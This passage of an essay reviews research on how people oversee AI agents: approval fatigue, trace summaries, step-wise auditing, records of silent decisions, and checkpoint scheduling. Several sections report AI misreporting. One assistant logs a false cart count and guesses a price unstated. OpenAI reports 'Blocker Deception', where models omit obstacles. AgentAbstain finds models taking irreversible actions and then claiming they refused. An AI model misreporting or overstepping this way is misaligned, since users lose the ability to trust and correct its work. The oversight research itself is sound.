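One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The shift from approving to interrupting looks like such adaptation. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a many-step plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that users have enough time to adapt, since agents are improving so quickly.

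Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include limits on what an agent may do without approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this kind of rule with 113 people. An agent could also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, or ask the user at a critical step what assumption the approval rests on. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also accept automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, so they disagree with Anthropic more about what should happen to the person than about whether to use such checks.

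This position paper does not test its proposals together, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough assessment of some of them. Breaks would help if people came back as they were at the start of a session, but at that point people in the trial caught only 17 per cent of dangerous commands. Reviewing a whole unit of work looks more promising, because users engage with plans.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the user catches them. Anthropic did something similar to its testers. An employer who did this regularly would learn who had stopped reading prompts and could offer them a break or retraining. The tests might also make reading prompts more worthwhile. In the earlier example, with one dangerous command every ten working days, one planted command a day would make suspicious prompts 11 times as common. But users would have to spend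 time on false emergencies, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use such monitoring to judge staff.

They do not think better explanations would be enough. Users rarely study the details, and an explanation may settle their opinion before they have formed their own. A trial at Anthropic gives some support to the last point. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

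When the analysts had to justify their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Approval fatigue can hardly explain the result, because these were experts who had been given honest reasons and were making only a handful of decisions, which they had every incentive to think about. However, neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not a mistake. Every analyst also received the agent's arguments, so the trial can't show whether they would have deferred less without them.

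One possible remedy on Mitchell and colleagues' list is to have users write down their own view before they see the agent's. This may offer limited protection, because the agent's preference also made analysts much more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Users could do this for a few important commands, but it would be impractical for hundreds a day. Many of the other measures, such as having a colleague take the next shift, need an employer to organise them, so they are not available to someone whose assistant books appointments and pays bills at home.

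## Reviewing the record of what a web assistant did

Users of a web assistant often return after it has finished a task, when there is nothing left to approve and they must judge whether the result is right. Assistants usually support this with a trace, a record of their plans, actions, stated reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes with such a record. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental assistant that works in a web browser and can also run code and handle files.

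### What the trace shows

Suppose a user asks Magentic-UI how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The trace starts with the request and a plan, which the user can edit before the assistant acts on it. As the assistant works, it adds a line of text for each action, such as a search or a click. The lines for each step of the plan collapse into a short summary. Next to the text, the user can watch the browser live or page through screenshots that Magentic-UI takes at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The trace ends with a final answer and a summary of how the assistant reached it.

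Magentic-UI also asks for permission before it does anything irreversible, much as coding assistants do. Looking up the wrong price is reversible, so it doesn't trigger a request, and the user can catch the mistake only by checking the work.

### Errors that survived review

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time, to reflect how people are likely to do other things while an assistant works. All were familiar with this kind of software but not with Magentic-UI. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

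| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The assistant's most common fault in the aquarium task was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it, which happened in six attempts. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. Some users noticed warning signs but carried on. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the assistant was not on the aquarium's official website.

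The error in the recipe task is harder to see. In most failed attempts, the assistant didn't scroll down to the site's appetiser recipes, although that section's heading was visible. A trace lists what the assistant did, so it omits any part of the page that the assistant never looked at.

One user noticed that the assistant had found only five of the six relevant recipes but decided that five were probably enough. Leaving this error uncorrected was not a failure of oversight, because an explanation is sufficient if it lets the user recognize an error and choose whether to intervene.

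### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter versions. One was a flowchart that showed the main actions as boxes in order. Another was a citation summary, which explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.

The third version, a specification, gave less detail about the process and more about the result. It listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the assistant had met. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered only Fridays. Below these, it listed the assumptions the assistant had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

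Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, then used each kind of summary to judge finished answers. The full trace was always available beside the summary. Participants could also reply that there was not enough information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
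| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The difference between 39 and 65 per cent is only six judgements (9 of 23 against 15 of 23). Each kind of summary also had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done better because the errors in its tasks were easier to spot. The specification was also the slowest, perhaps because participants using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

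Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Half of them accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows the method but not how well the assistant carried out each step. Others accepted a wrong answer because the screen showed evidence for everything they could think to check.

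### Faster checks, no more errors found

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so clicking a requirement or an assumption opened the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to judge each one.

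The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. This puts seconds and confidence ratings on the same scale. For two separate groups of answers, the formula is

g = (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1)) × (m₁ − m₂) / s

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers, and s the standard deviation of the two groups combined. The first bracket is a correction for small samples, which otherwise tend to exaggerate the effect. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the gap of 41 seconds is 0.67 standard deviations, and the correction brings it to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

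| | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time to catch an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

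Accuracy rose from 73 per cent with the original display to 77 per cent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught no more errors with the new display, finding 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The difference arose because they rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted an answer felt much surer when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so a user who rechecked answers they felt unsure about would have rechecked a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones. With the new interface, the ratings were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so feeling unsure no longer helped users decide which answers to recheck.

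### What twelve people can show

These estimates are very imprecise. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized decline to a large improvement, so the study doesn't rule out an effect in either direction. A study of this kind would need roughly 240 participants to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.18, assuming that people's gains vary about as much as their scores. The interval for the time it took to catch an error also includes zero.

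Only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero, and only just. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats 22 missed errors as if they came from 22 different people. The researchers also made several comparisons, so one interval could easily exclude zero by chance.

Though small, the study shows that people can miss errors even when conditions favor finding them. The participants had used agents before, knew that their job was to find errors, and had several minutes and a browser to check each answer. They still missed 11 of the 24 errors with each display. Many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays but saves little time.

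Conditions for catching mistakes are worse at home. Users rarely sit down just to look for mistakes, and fewer than half of an assistant's answers are wrong. As with permission prompts, the rarer errors are, the less reason users have to read carefully.

### Too long to read, too short to check

A complete trace contains the faulty step, or the place where a step is missing, but few people will read far enough to find it. Even with the new interface, checking one answer took 221 seconds, so a user with 20 minutes could check five. The imaginary day of 400 decisions described at the start consisted of about 55 errands. If each took as long to check as one of these answers, checking them all would take about three hours and 20 minutes.

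A summary is quicker to read, but someone has to decide what to leave out before anyone knows which step is faulty. "Looked up day tickets and annual passes, then compared the cost of four visits" fairly describes the aquarium task, and the method is sound. But the words "looked up" hide that the youth price was a guess. A reader who judges the method will approve it, as participants did.

Participants' preferences reflect this conflict. They ranked the original display last for overall preference, behind the three summaries. But the eight people who also ranked how well each one helped them check an answer put the original first, because it had the most detail.

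Summarising the exceptions instead of the process can ease the conflict. A note such as "Couldn't find the youth price, so used an estimate" is shorter than any account of the method and would have pointed to the fault in six of the aquarium attempts. Participants praised the lists of assumptions for this reason, and one said the specification was the only summary that showed what the assistant had failed to find.

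A list of assumptions has no natural end. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and Washington residents paid less. Magentic-UI consistently treated users as residents when it looked up the Seattle Children's Museum, which puts all its prices on one page, but as non-residents at the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that the assumption depended on the easiest path through the website. If an assistant takes that path without registering it as a choice, it will not list it as an assumption.

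### When the record itself is wrong

So far, the trace has been accurate but hard for the reader to use. In the one pizza attempt that failed, the trace was wrong. The user had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the assistant logged that the cart now held three items. The user believed this, but the cart in the browser held two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the mistake, because the user was checking the assistant's work against its own report.

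A summary based on a false trace will repeat the falsehood and may make it more convincing. In the second and third studies, the researchers wrote the summaries by hand and deliberately followed the trace, so they ticked any requirement it recorded as met, even if the assistant had not met it. This is realistic, since a program that summarises traces may have no other information. The researchers suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. One participant remarked that a tick makes the system look "100% confident".

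A report can also mislead by leaving something out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company's new models did about as well as their predecessor on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding assistant, substantially reduce the omissions. The result suggests that reports won't necessarily become more complete as models become more capable.

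Suppose a user asks an assistant to add up the expenses from five receipts, and one of the files is missing. The assistant adds up the other four and reports the total without mentioning the missing file. Each sentence in the report may be true, and the user has no reason to suspect a problem. An omission like this is harder to catch than a false statement because there is no claim for the user to check against a screenshot or a shopping cart.

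A list of requirements that the user approves before the work starts would help here. If the list has a row for each receipt, the missing receipt leaves its row without evidence. This protection depends on who fills in the rows, because an assistant that can tick a row without showing the receipt can turn the omission into a false statement.

The best remedy for false statements is evidence that the assistant didn't write, such as screenshots, which ordinary software can take automatically. However, Magentic-UI sometimes took a screenshot before the page had loaded, and the researchers had to replace it by hand. Anthropic's automated check for coding commands similarly evaluates commands without using the assistant's explanations.

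When a task leaves a visible result, the user should look at that first. Opening the cart, the calendar or the sent mail folder takes a few seconds and doesn't rely on the assistant's report. Research tasks can't be checked this way, because a list of five recipes looks complete even if the assistant missed a sixth. One participant in the third study complained of having to trust that the search was complete: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

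### Correcting a spreadsheet step by step

Several users of Magentic-UI wanted to go back to a faulty step, change it and let the assistant continue from there. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an assistant for Microsoft Excel, called PISTA, that lets people do this while the work is in progress. It pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas, or has made a choice that later steps depend on, and bundles smaller operations together. (When an assistant should stop is a difficult question in its own right.)

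At each pause, PISTA explains what it did and why, and shows the formula with its input and output cells. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version so that the user can compare the two. The researchers added branches after testing a simpler version with eight people, five of whom hesitated to correct anything because they couldn't predict what else would change.

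In the main study, 16 people did one task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. After using PISTA, participants could better explain what the assistant had done. Their explanations contained an average of 4.38 relevant points, such as a formula or the reason for a change, compared with 2.94 for the other version. Their instructions to PISTA were also shorter, at 13 words instead of 28, because they could point to a step instead of describing the whole task again.

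However, the finished spreadsheets were hardly better. Participants completed 53 per cent of the subtasks with PISTA and 50 per cent without it. Each session had five subtasks, so this is one more completed subtask in every six or seven sessions. Participants also identified 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but this count includes problems that the tool itself flagged. The count also depends on how many problems there were to find, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean that people were more alert.

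Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the assistant makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work are not enough. Their evidence that taking part improves understanding is fairly good, but the evidence that it improves results is much weaker. It could even make results worse, since one participant trusted PISTA more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Checking less would be reasonable if PISTA's work were more accurate, but the success rates give little sign that it is.

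Spreadsheets have an advantage over websites when the assistant's account is wrong, because a user who doubts the description of a formula can click on the cell and read the actual formula. Yet only six of the 16 participants used PISTA's display of formulas, while 15 used the branches. Some of the ten who didn't use the formula display may have preferred to check the cells themselves, or to trust the explanation in words.

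The method also needs the user to be present. The tasks were meant to take up to 15 minutes, so someone with 20 minutes a day could supervise one a day this way. The method is better suited to a tax return, where one wrong formula can make everything after it wrong, than to a day of small errands.

### Explaining why nothing happened

When an assistant decides not to act, the user usually has no record of the decision. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) tried to provide one. Their assistant, SpotMe, watches people explore a page of public statistics and offers help without being asked. Every 15 seconds it reviews the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity, then stays silent, asks whether the user wants help, or helps directly.

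To choose, SpotMe weighs how strong its evidence is, how much help it could give, what might go wrong if it didn't step in, and how disruptive stepping in would be if it had misread the situation. For example, if a user says that 70 per cent of the people in a chart are Black and the chart shows 35 per cent, the evidence is strong and the mistake matters, so SpotMe corrects it. If SpotMe doesn't step in, an audit panel can show what it detected, what help it considered and why it offered none.

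Sometimes a setting explains the assistant's choice. In one example, a user has switched off help with interpreting the data and later picks a county to look at because of rumours about it. SpotMe would have suggested caution, but the setting prevents it. SpotMe records this, so a user who disagrees knows which setting to change.

Checking every 15 seconds produces 240 decisions an hour, far more than anyone would read about. The panel therefore shows only some of the silent decisions and skips repeated ones when nothing has changed.

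Sixteen people tried SpotMe in sessions of about 90 minutes. Before they saw the panel, three had taken SpotMe's silence for a delay or thought it was waiting for a question. Afterwards they described the silence as a decision. All 16 agreed that seeing these decisions helped them understand how SpotMe worked. One participant understood that SpotMe had stayed silent because she had found what she was looking for, but she would still have liked it to confirm that she was in the right place.

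Five participants could see what SpotMe had observed but still wondered how it had drawn its conclusions. When an entry suggested that one of them had seemed confused, she asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" The panel's explanations also may not be accurate, because they are written for the user and are not a record of the computation behind the decision. Khan and colleagues asked whether the explanations helped people understand SpotMe, but did not test whether people could tell a wrong decision to stay silent from a right one. A researcher also introduced the panel and gave participants 15 to 20 minutes to explore it, and few people would spend that long on it on their own.

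The idea could help with the unanswered emails that leave no event to report. Suppose an assistant goes through 300 messages, considers replying to 12 of them and decides against it. A list of those 12, with a short reason for each, takes a few minutes to read, and the user can reply to any that the assistant misjudged. The list would omit a letter from a child's school that the assistant mistook for advertising, because the assistant never considered replying to it. To find that letter, the user would also need to see some of the other 288 messages.

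A record of silent decisions may also make people more willing to restrain an assistant. One participant decided that SpotMe should ask before helping, partly because she could look up later what it had considered. Of the nine people who let SpotMe keep watching the screen, listening, and following the mouse and keyboard, four still told it to ask first or stay silent.

Reading the panel doesn't change what SpotMe does next. One participant disagreed with a decision and wanted to tell it, "Don't stay silent next time", but he could change only general settings, such as which kinds of help to allow. Another participant, by contrast, noticed that a negative comment he had made earlier seemed to affect a later decision, and he objected to having one reaction treated as an instruction for the future.

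## Choosing when an assistant should stop and ask

SpotMe chooses between staying silent, asking and helping. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for this choice, developed using LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. The rule picks the option that is worth most on average, taking into account the annoyance of a needless question. It suits a single decision, but an assistant that takes 30 steps in a row needs something more, because an early mistake can ruin the steps that build on it.

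### A rule for one decision

LookOut used the wording of each message to estimate p, the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz's rule also requires a value for each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The values in this table are made up.

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1.0 |

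An option's expected value is its first number times p plus its second number times 1 − p. This gives p for acting, 0.8 + 0.1p for asking, and 1 − 0.6p for silence. Silence is best when p is below about 0.29, acting when p is above about 0.89, and asking in between.

These thresholds shift with the user's situation. If the user is busy and each question lowers utility by an extra 0.15, asking is best only between 0.50 and 0.72. Horvitz adds that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. LookOut also timed its offers, waiting longer if the message was long.

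A wrong guess by LookOut did little harm, because LookOut only filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. A mistake with permanent effects is much worse. If an unwanted action were worth −10 in the table instead of 0, the program should act without asking only when it is more than 99 per cent sure.

### Why a chain of steps is different

If each step of a 30-step task independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. With the values in the table, Horvitz's rule would let every step go ahead, because 95 per cent is above the 89 per cent threshold, yet nearly four in five such tasks would contain an error.

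It also matters how early an error occurs. If an assistant enters the wrong dates at the start of a travel booking, it will probably have to redo the hotel, the flights and the restaurant, while a similar error in the last step affects only that step. Checking every step would limit the damage but interrupt the user 30 times. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where to put a smaller number of checkpoints.

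### How people look for a mistake

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks: planning a trip, buying pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking in a video game. Participants checked every step of their first task, but in the other four they checked only the finished result. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. Checking every step was no more attractive, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself."

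Most participants dealt with errors in the same way, which Zhou and colleagues call the Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo pattern. They first checked whether the result was right. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then told the agent how to correct that step, and the agent redid it and everything after it. The set-up encouraged this pattern, since participants usually saw a finished result before they looked for its faults. A few participants departed from the pattern.

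### The expected time to get a task right

The model turns this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time from there to a correct result is

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + F(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

- C(j) is the time the user needs to confirm whether the work is right after step j.
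- P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps since the last check succeeded, which is the product of their success probabilities. V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task, with later checkpoints in the best places.
- Q(m) is the probability that step m is the first to go wrong. Every step between i and m has to succeed, and then m has to fail.
- D(m) is the time to inspect the steps one by one as far as m, F(m) the time to explain the correction, and R(m) the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.
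- V(m − 1) is the expected time for the rest of the task from the last correct step.

The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step because it takes the same time wherever the checkpoints are. Zhou and colleagues also drop F(m) when they choose checkpoints, because someone has to explain the correction no matter when the error is found.

### Working backwards from the last step

The best place for one checkpoint depends on where the later ones are, so the program starts at the end of the task, where a check is required. In the paper's example, five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

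If only step 5 remains, the check takes one unit. There is a 15 per cent chance that the step is wrong, in which case the user inspects it, the agent redoes it, and the process starts again from the check. The expected time V therefore satisfies V = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V), which gives 1.53 units.

With steps 4 and 5 left, the program compares two options. Checking after each step takes 3.06 units on average, while checking only after step 5 takes 2.39, so it chooses the second. It then repeats the comparison for each earlier step, starting with step 3.

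| Next step | Best place for the next check | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 4 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 2 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 1 | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The best schedule for the whole task has checks after steps 2 and 5. It takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

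The first check comes early because steps 1 and 2 are unreliable. The chance that both are correct is only 49 per cent, so without a check the agent would build three more steps on a mistake in about half of all runs. The chance that the last three steps are all correct is 65 per cent, and one check is enough for them. Every check takes time, but a check in an unreliable stretch is more likely to save at least that much time by preventing rework. Zhou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated 16-step task, where the best schedule put checkpoints closer together around four less reliable steps.

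The schedule also depends on what the user finds. If step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, the next check comes after step 3 instead of step 5, because the agent is about to attempt the risky step 2 again. In the model, that second attempt has the same 70 per cent chance of success, which seems pessimistic when the user has just explained what went wrong.

### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Both versions had an error in the same place. Each participant also did one task without an error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time.

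With the model's checkpoints, tasks took 229 seconds on average instead of 265, a saving of 13.54 per cent. The saving was 17 per cent for shopping, 16 per cent for cooking and 7 per cent for image editing. Almost all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29 per cent less time. Checkpoints saved about 2 per cent when the error was in the middle, and made tasks 4.5 per cent slower when it was near the end.

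Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check. Most also thought the intermediate checks saved time, and a minority found them disruptive.

The experiment provides much less evidence about accuracy. In the participants' opinion, the checkpoints reduced errors (81 per cent agreed), but the published results don't include the share of errors that people caught under each schedule. A user could therefore have finished faster by approving something wrong.

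The 13.54 per cent saving also appears to cover only tasks that contained an error, since the comparison uses 144 pairs, three for each participant. In a task without an error, extra checks can only add time. At the reliability the researchers assumed for shopping (eight steps at 87.5 per cent each), about a third of tasks would have no error, so the average saving across all tasks would be smaller.

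More importantly for someone with 20 minutes a day, the agent's work took up 78 per cent of the measured time. Zhou and colleagues report savings of 22 per cent in time spent redoing work and 17 per cent in time spent on diagnosis. If these percentages apply to all the agent's working time and all the diagnosis time, they amount to about 48 and 4 seconds per task. Since the total fell by only 36 seconds, users must have spent roughly 17 seconds more confirming, so the checkpoints would have reduced waiting but required more of users' attention.

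The best schedule for checks depends on whether the user has to wait while the assistant works. If the user is doing something else and redoing a step takes none of their time, the best schedule in the five-step example is a single check at the end. People who have to wait should get earlier checks, even for the same task.

The number of checks may also matter more than their exact positions. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues compared their calculated schedule with checkpoints at random steps. Too few or too many random checks wasted a lot of time, but the best random policy was only slightly slower than the calculated schedule. Every step in a simulated task was equally reliable, and careful placement should help more when some steps are much riskier than others.

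### When the user misses the error

The model assumes that a user who looks at faulty work always recognises the fault. In the study of Magentic-UI, people whose only job was to find errors missed 11 of 24. A missed error does more harm than a wasted check, because the model then treats everything up to that point as correct. When the result later turns out to be wrong, the user searches only the steps after the approved one and never finds the cause.

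*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for how missed errors add up. If each accepted step has a probability q of being wrong, a chain of n steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose the user checks every step of the earlier 30-step task but catches only half of the errors. Out of 1,000 attempts at a step, 950 are right and 25 are wrong but accepted, so q is 25/975, or 2.6 per cent. The whole task is then right 46 per cent of the time, which is better than 21 per cent without checks but a poor result for 30 interruptions. If the user caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial, the task would be right 26 per cent of the time.

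The evidence on inattentive approval also undermines the formula's assumption that one check doesn't affect the next, so that the twentieth is as reliable as the first. If attention falls as checks accumulate, each extra check makes the later ones less useful, and the best schedule has fewer checks than the formula gives. Participants in the experiment took 38 per cent less time over each confirmation when they had more of them. Zhou and colleagues think this was because there were fewer steps to consider each time, which is plausible, but people who had stopped looking carefully would also have been faster.

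*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a checkpoint that was valid when the user approved it may no longer justify continuing later. For example, a hotel room that the user accepted at step 2 may have sold out by step 5.

### When it isn't clear what counts as correct

The model assumes that every step is either right or wrong and that users know which. This assumption fits buying the items on a shopping list better than planning a holiday. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that takes 30 actions to build a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Each calculation may be correct, but the agent misunderstood the goal, and that mistake affects every step at once. The model instead treats steps as separate risks.

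Gulati and colleagues measured how soon an agent needs to know the goal by removing information from task instructions and supplying it later in a user message. In one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the missing part of the goal had a 40 per cent success rate, counting a case as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The success rate rose to 78 per cent when agents learned it a tenth of the way through, almost as high as with complete instructions. It was only 50 per cent when they learned it 30 per cent of the way through, and by 70 per cent of the way through the information no longer helped. A missing data source was less urgent, and supplying it halfway through still helped somewhat.

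An assistant should therefore ask about the goal at the start, before there is any work to check. The three models that Gulati and colleagues observed without such help didn't ask in time. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 per cent of sessions, but on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent of sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better.

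In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that an assistant should act without asking if one option is acceptable under every plausible reading of the request. Suppose a user asks for a meeting "early next week", which may or may not include Wednesday. If everyone is free on Tuesday at ten, the assistant can book that time without asking whether Wednesday counts. The assistant should ask if each reading allows some option but no option fits them all. If nothing satisfies the request, it should suggest the smallest change that would make the request possible.

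*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) suggests that the assistant and user agree in advance which milestones and ambiguities call for a check. While it waits for an answer, the assistant can keep working by gathering material that will help the user decide.

### When nobody knows how reliable a step is

To place checkpoints, the program needs a success probability for every step. Zhou and colleagues estimated these probabilities from trial runs and used one for each kind of task. A personal assistant rarely does the same errand often enough to produce such estimates, and a new version of the model behind it makes old estimates obsolete.

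The best schedule of checks depends on how reliable each step is. In a simulated 16-step task, it had a check after nearly every step when each step was 70 per cent reliable, and only one check, at the end, when each was 99 per cent reliable. Users' impressions can't safely replace measurements of reliability. Many participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although its steps were less reliable than those of the other two tasks.

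An assistant might instead judge for itself when to ask, but its answers in a test can be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models short scenarios with a proposed action and asked whether they should act, request permission, request information or refuse. The models then had to carry out some of the same tasks using tools. All of them consulted the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 47.5 per cent of cases when judging and 4.2 per cent when acting. The cause is uncertain because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action.

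People don't always agree on when an assistant should ask. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios and were unanimous on only 79. An assistant whose schedule for asking suits the average user will therefore ask too often for some people and too rarely for others.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

Zhou and colleagues measure an error by the time lost, which assumes that the agent can always redo the work. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for actions like deleting a file or emailing the wrong person, and suggest compulsory checkpoints for such actions.

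Suppose step 5 in the five-step example pays for a booking that can't be refunded. Under the fastest schedule, the user's last check before the payment is after step 2, so there is a 23.5 per cent chance that step 3 or 4 is wrong when the assistant pays. Requiring a check after step 4 raises the expected time for the whole task only from 7.5 to 8.0 units, because the check also prevents some rework.

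Even if it prevented no rework, the extra check would justify the one unit of time it takes whenever the user's loss from a mistaken payment exceeds 1/0.235, or about 4.3 units. If a unit is ten seconds, that is 43 seconds, and the user would lose more than that on almost any wasted booking. With an inattentive user who catches only 13.6 per cent of errors, the loss would have to exceed about 31 units, or five minutes. Mistakes in many non-refundable bookings would still cause a loss that large, but few mistakes in routine steps would. Inattention is therefore a good reason to drop ordinary checkpoints, but a weaker reason to drop the check before an irreversible action.

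A check after step 4 can't catch a mistake in the payment itself, such as using the wrong card. The assistant would have to fill in the payment form, stop, and submit it only after the user has checked it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes software that enforces such a stop. When a user says "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", the software blocks the payment because two employees match the name and the user hasn't given a reason. Once those details are complete, it still blocks the payment until the user explicitly approves it.

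The order of steps matters too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who wants to cancel a flight and get a window seat on the next one. A careful assistant checks that the seat is available before it cancels the first flight. In tests of 17 models, some took an irreversible action first and then reported that they had refused. A user who believed the false report would not know there was damage to repair.

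A last-minute question also works better when the relevant fact is in view. *SEAM* (2026) tested this by asking agents themselves whether an action on a web page should go ahead, just before they confirmed it. When the reason to stop was on the page, in the website's own records, the question reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points. When the agent had read the reason in an email several steps earlier, the question made almost no difference. A user who sees only the final page of a payment may have the same difficulty, so the assistant should repeat the relevant fact, such as a client's request not to pay before Friday.

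An assistant that stopped before every action that is hard to undo would still interrupt most people too often. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) instructs models to involve a human only when an action both reaches a point of commitment and carries a real risk, for example because it is costly, destructive or sensitive. Shi and DiFranzo would also direct attention to moments of high uncertainty and to actions that affect other people.

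Current models apply such criteria unevenly. When Pochampally changed an action from reversible to irreversible, models' willingness to go ahead without asking fell by 17 to 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect. Pochampally tested each feature with only 12 pairs of scenarios, and some pairs differed in other ways. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that settled whether to ask, they made the right choice at least 97 per cent of the time.

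## Rules that users set in advance

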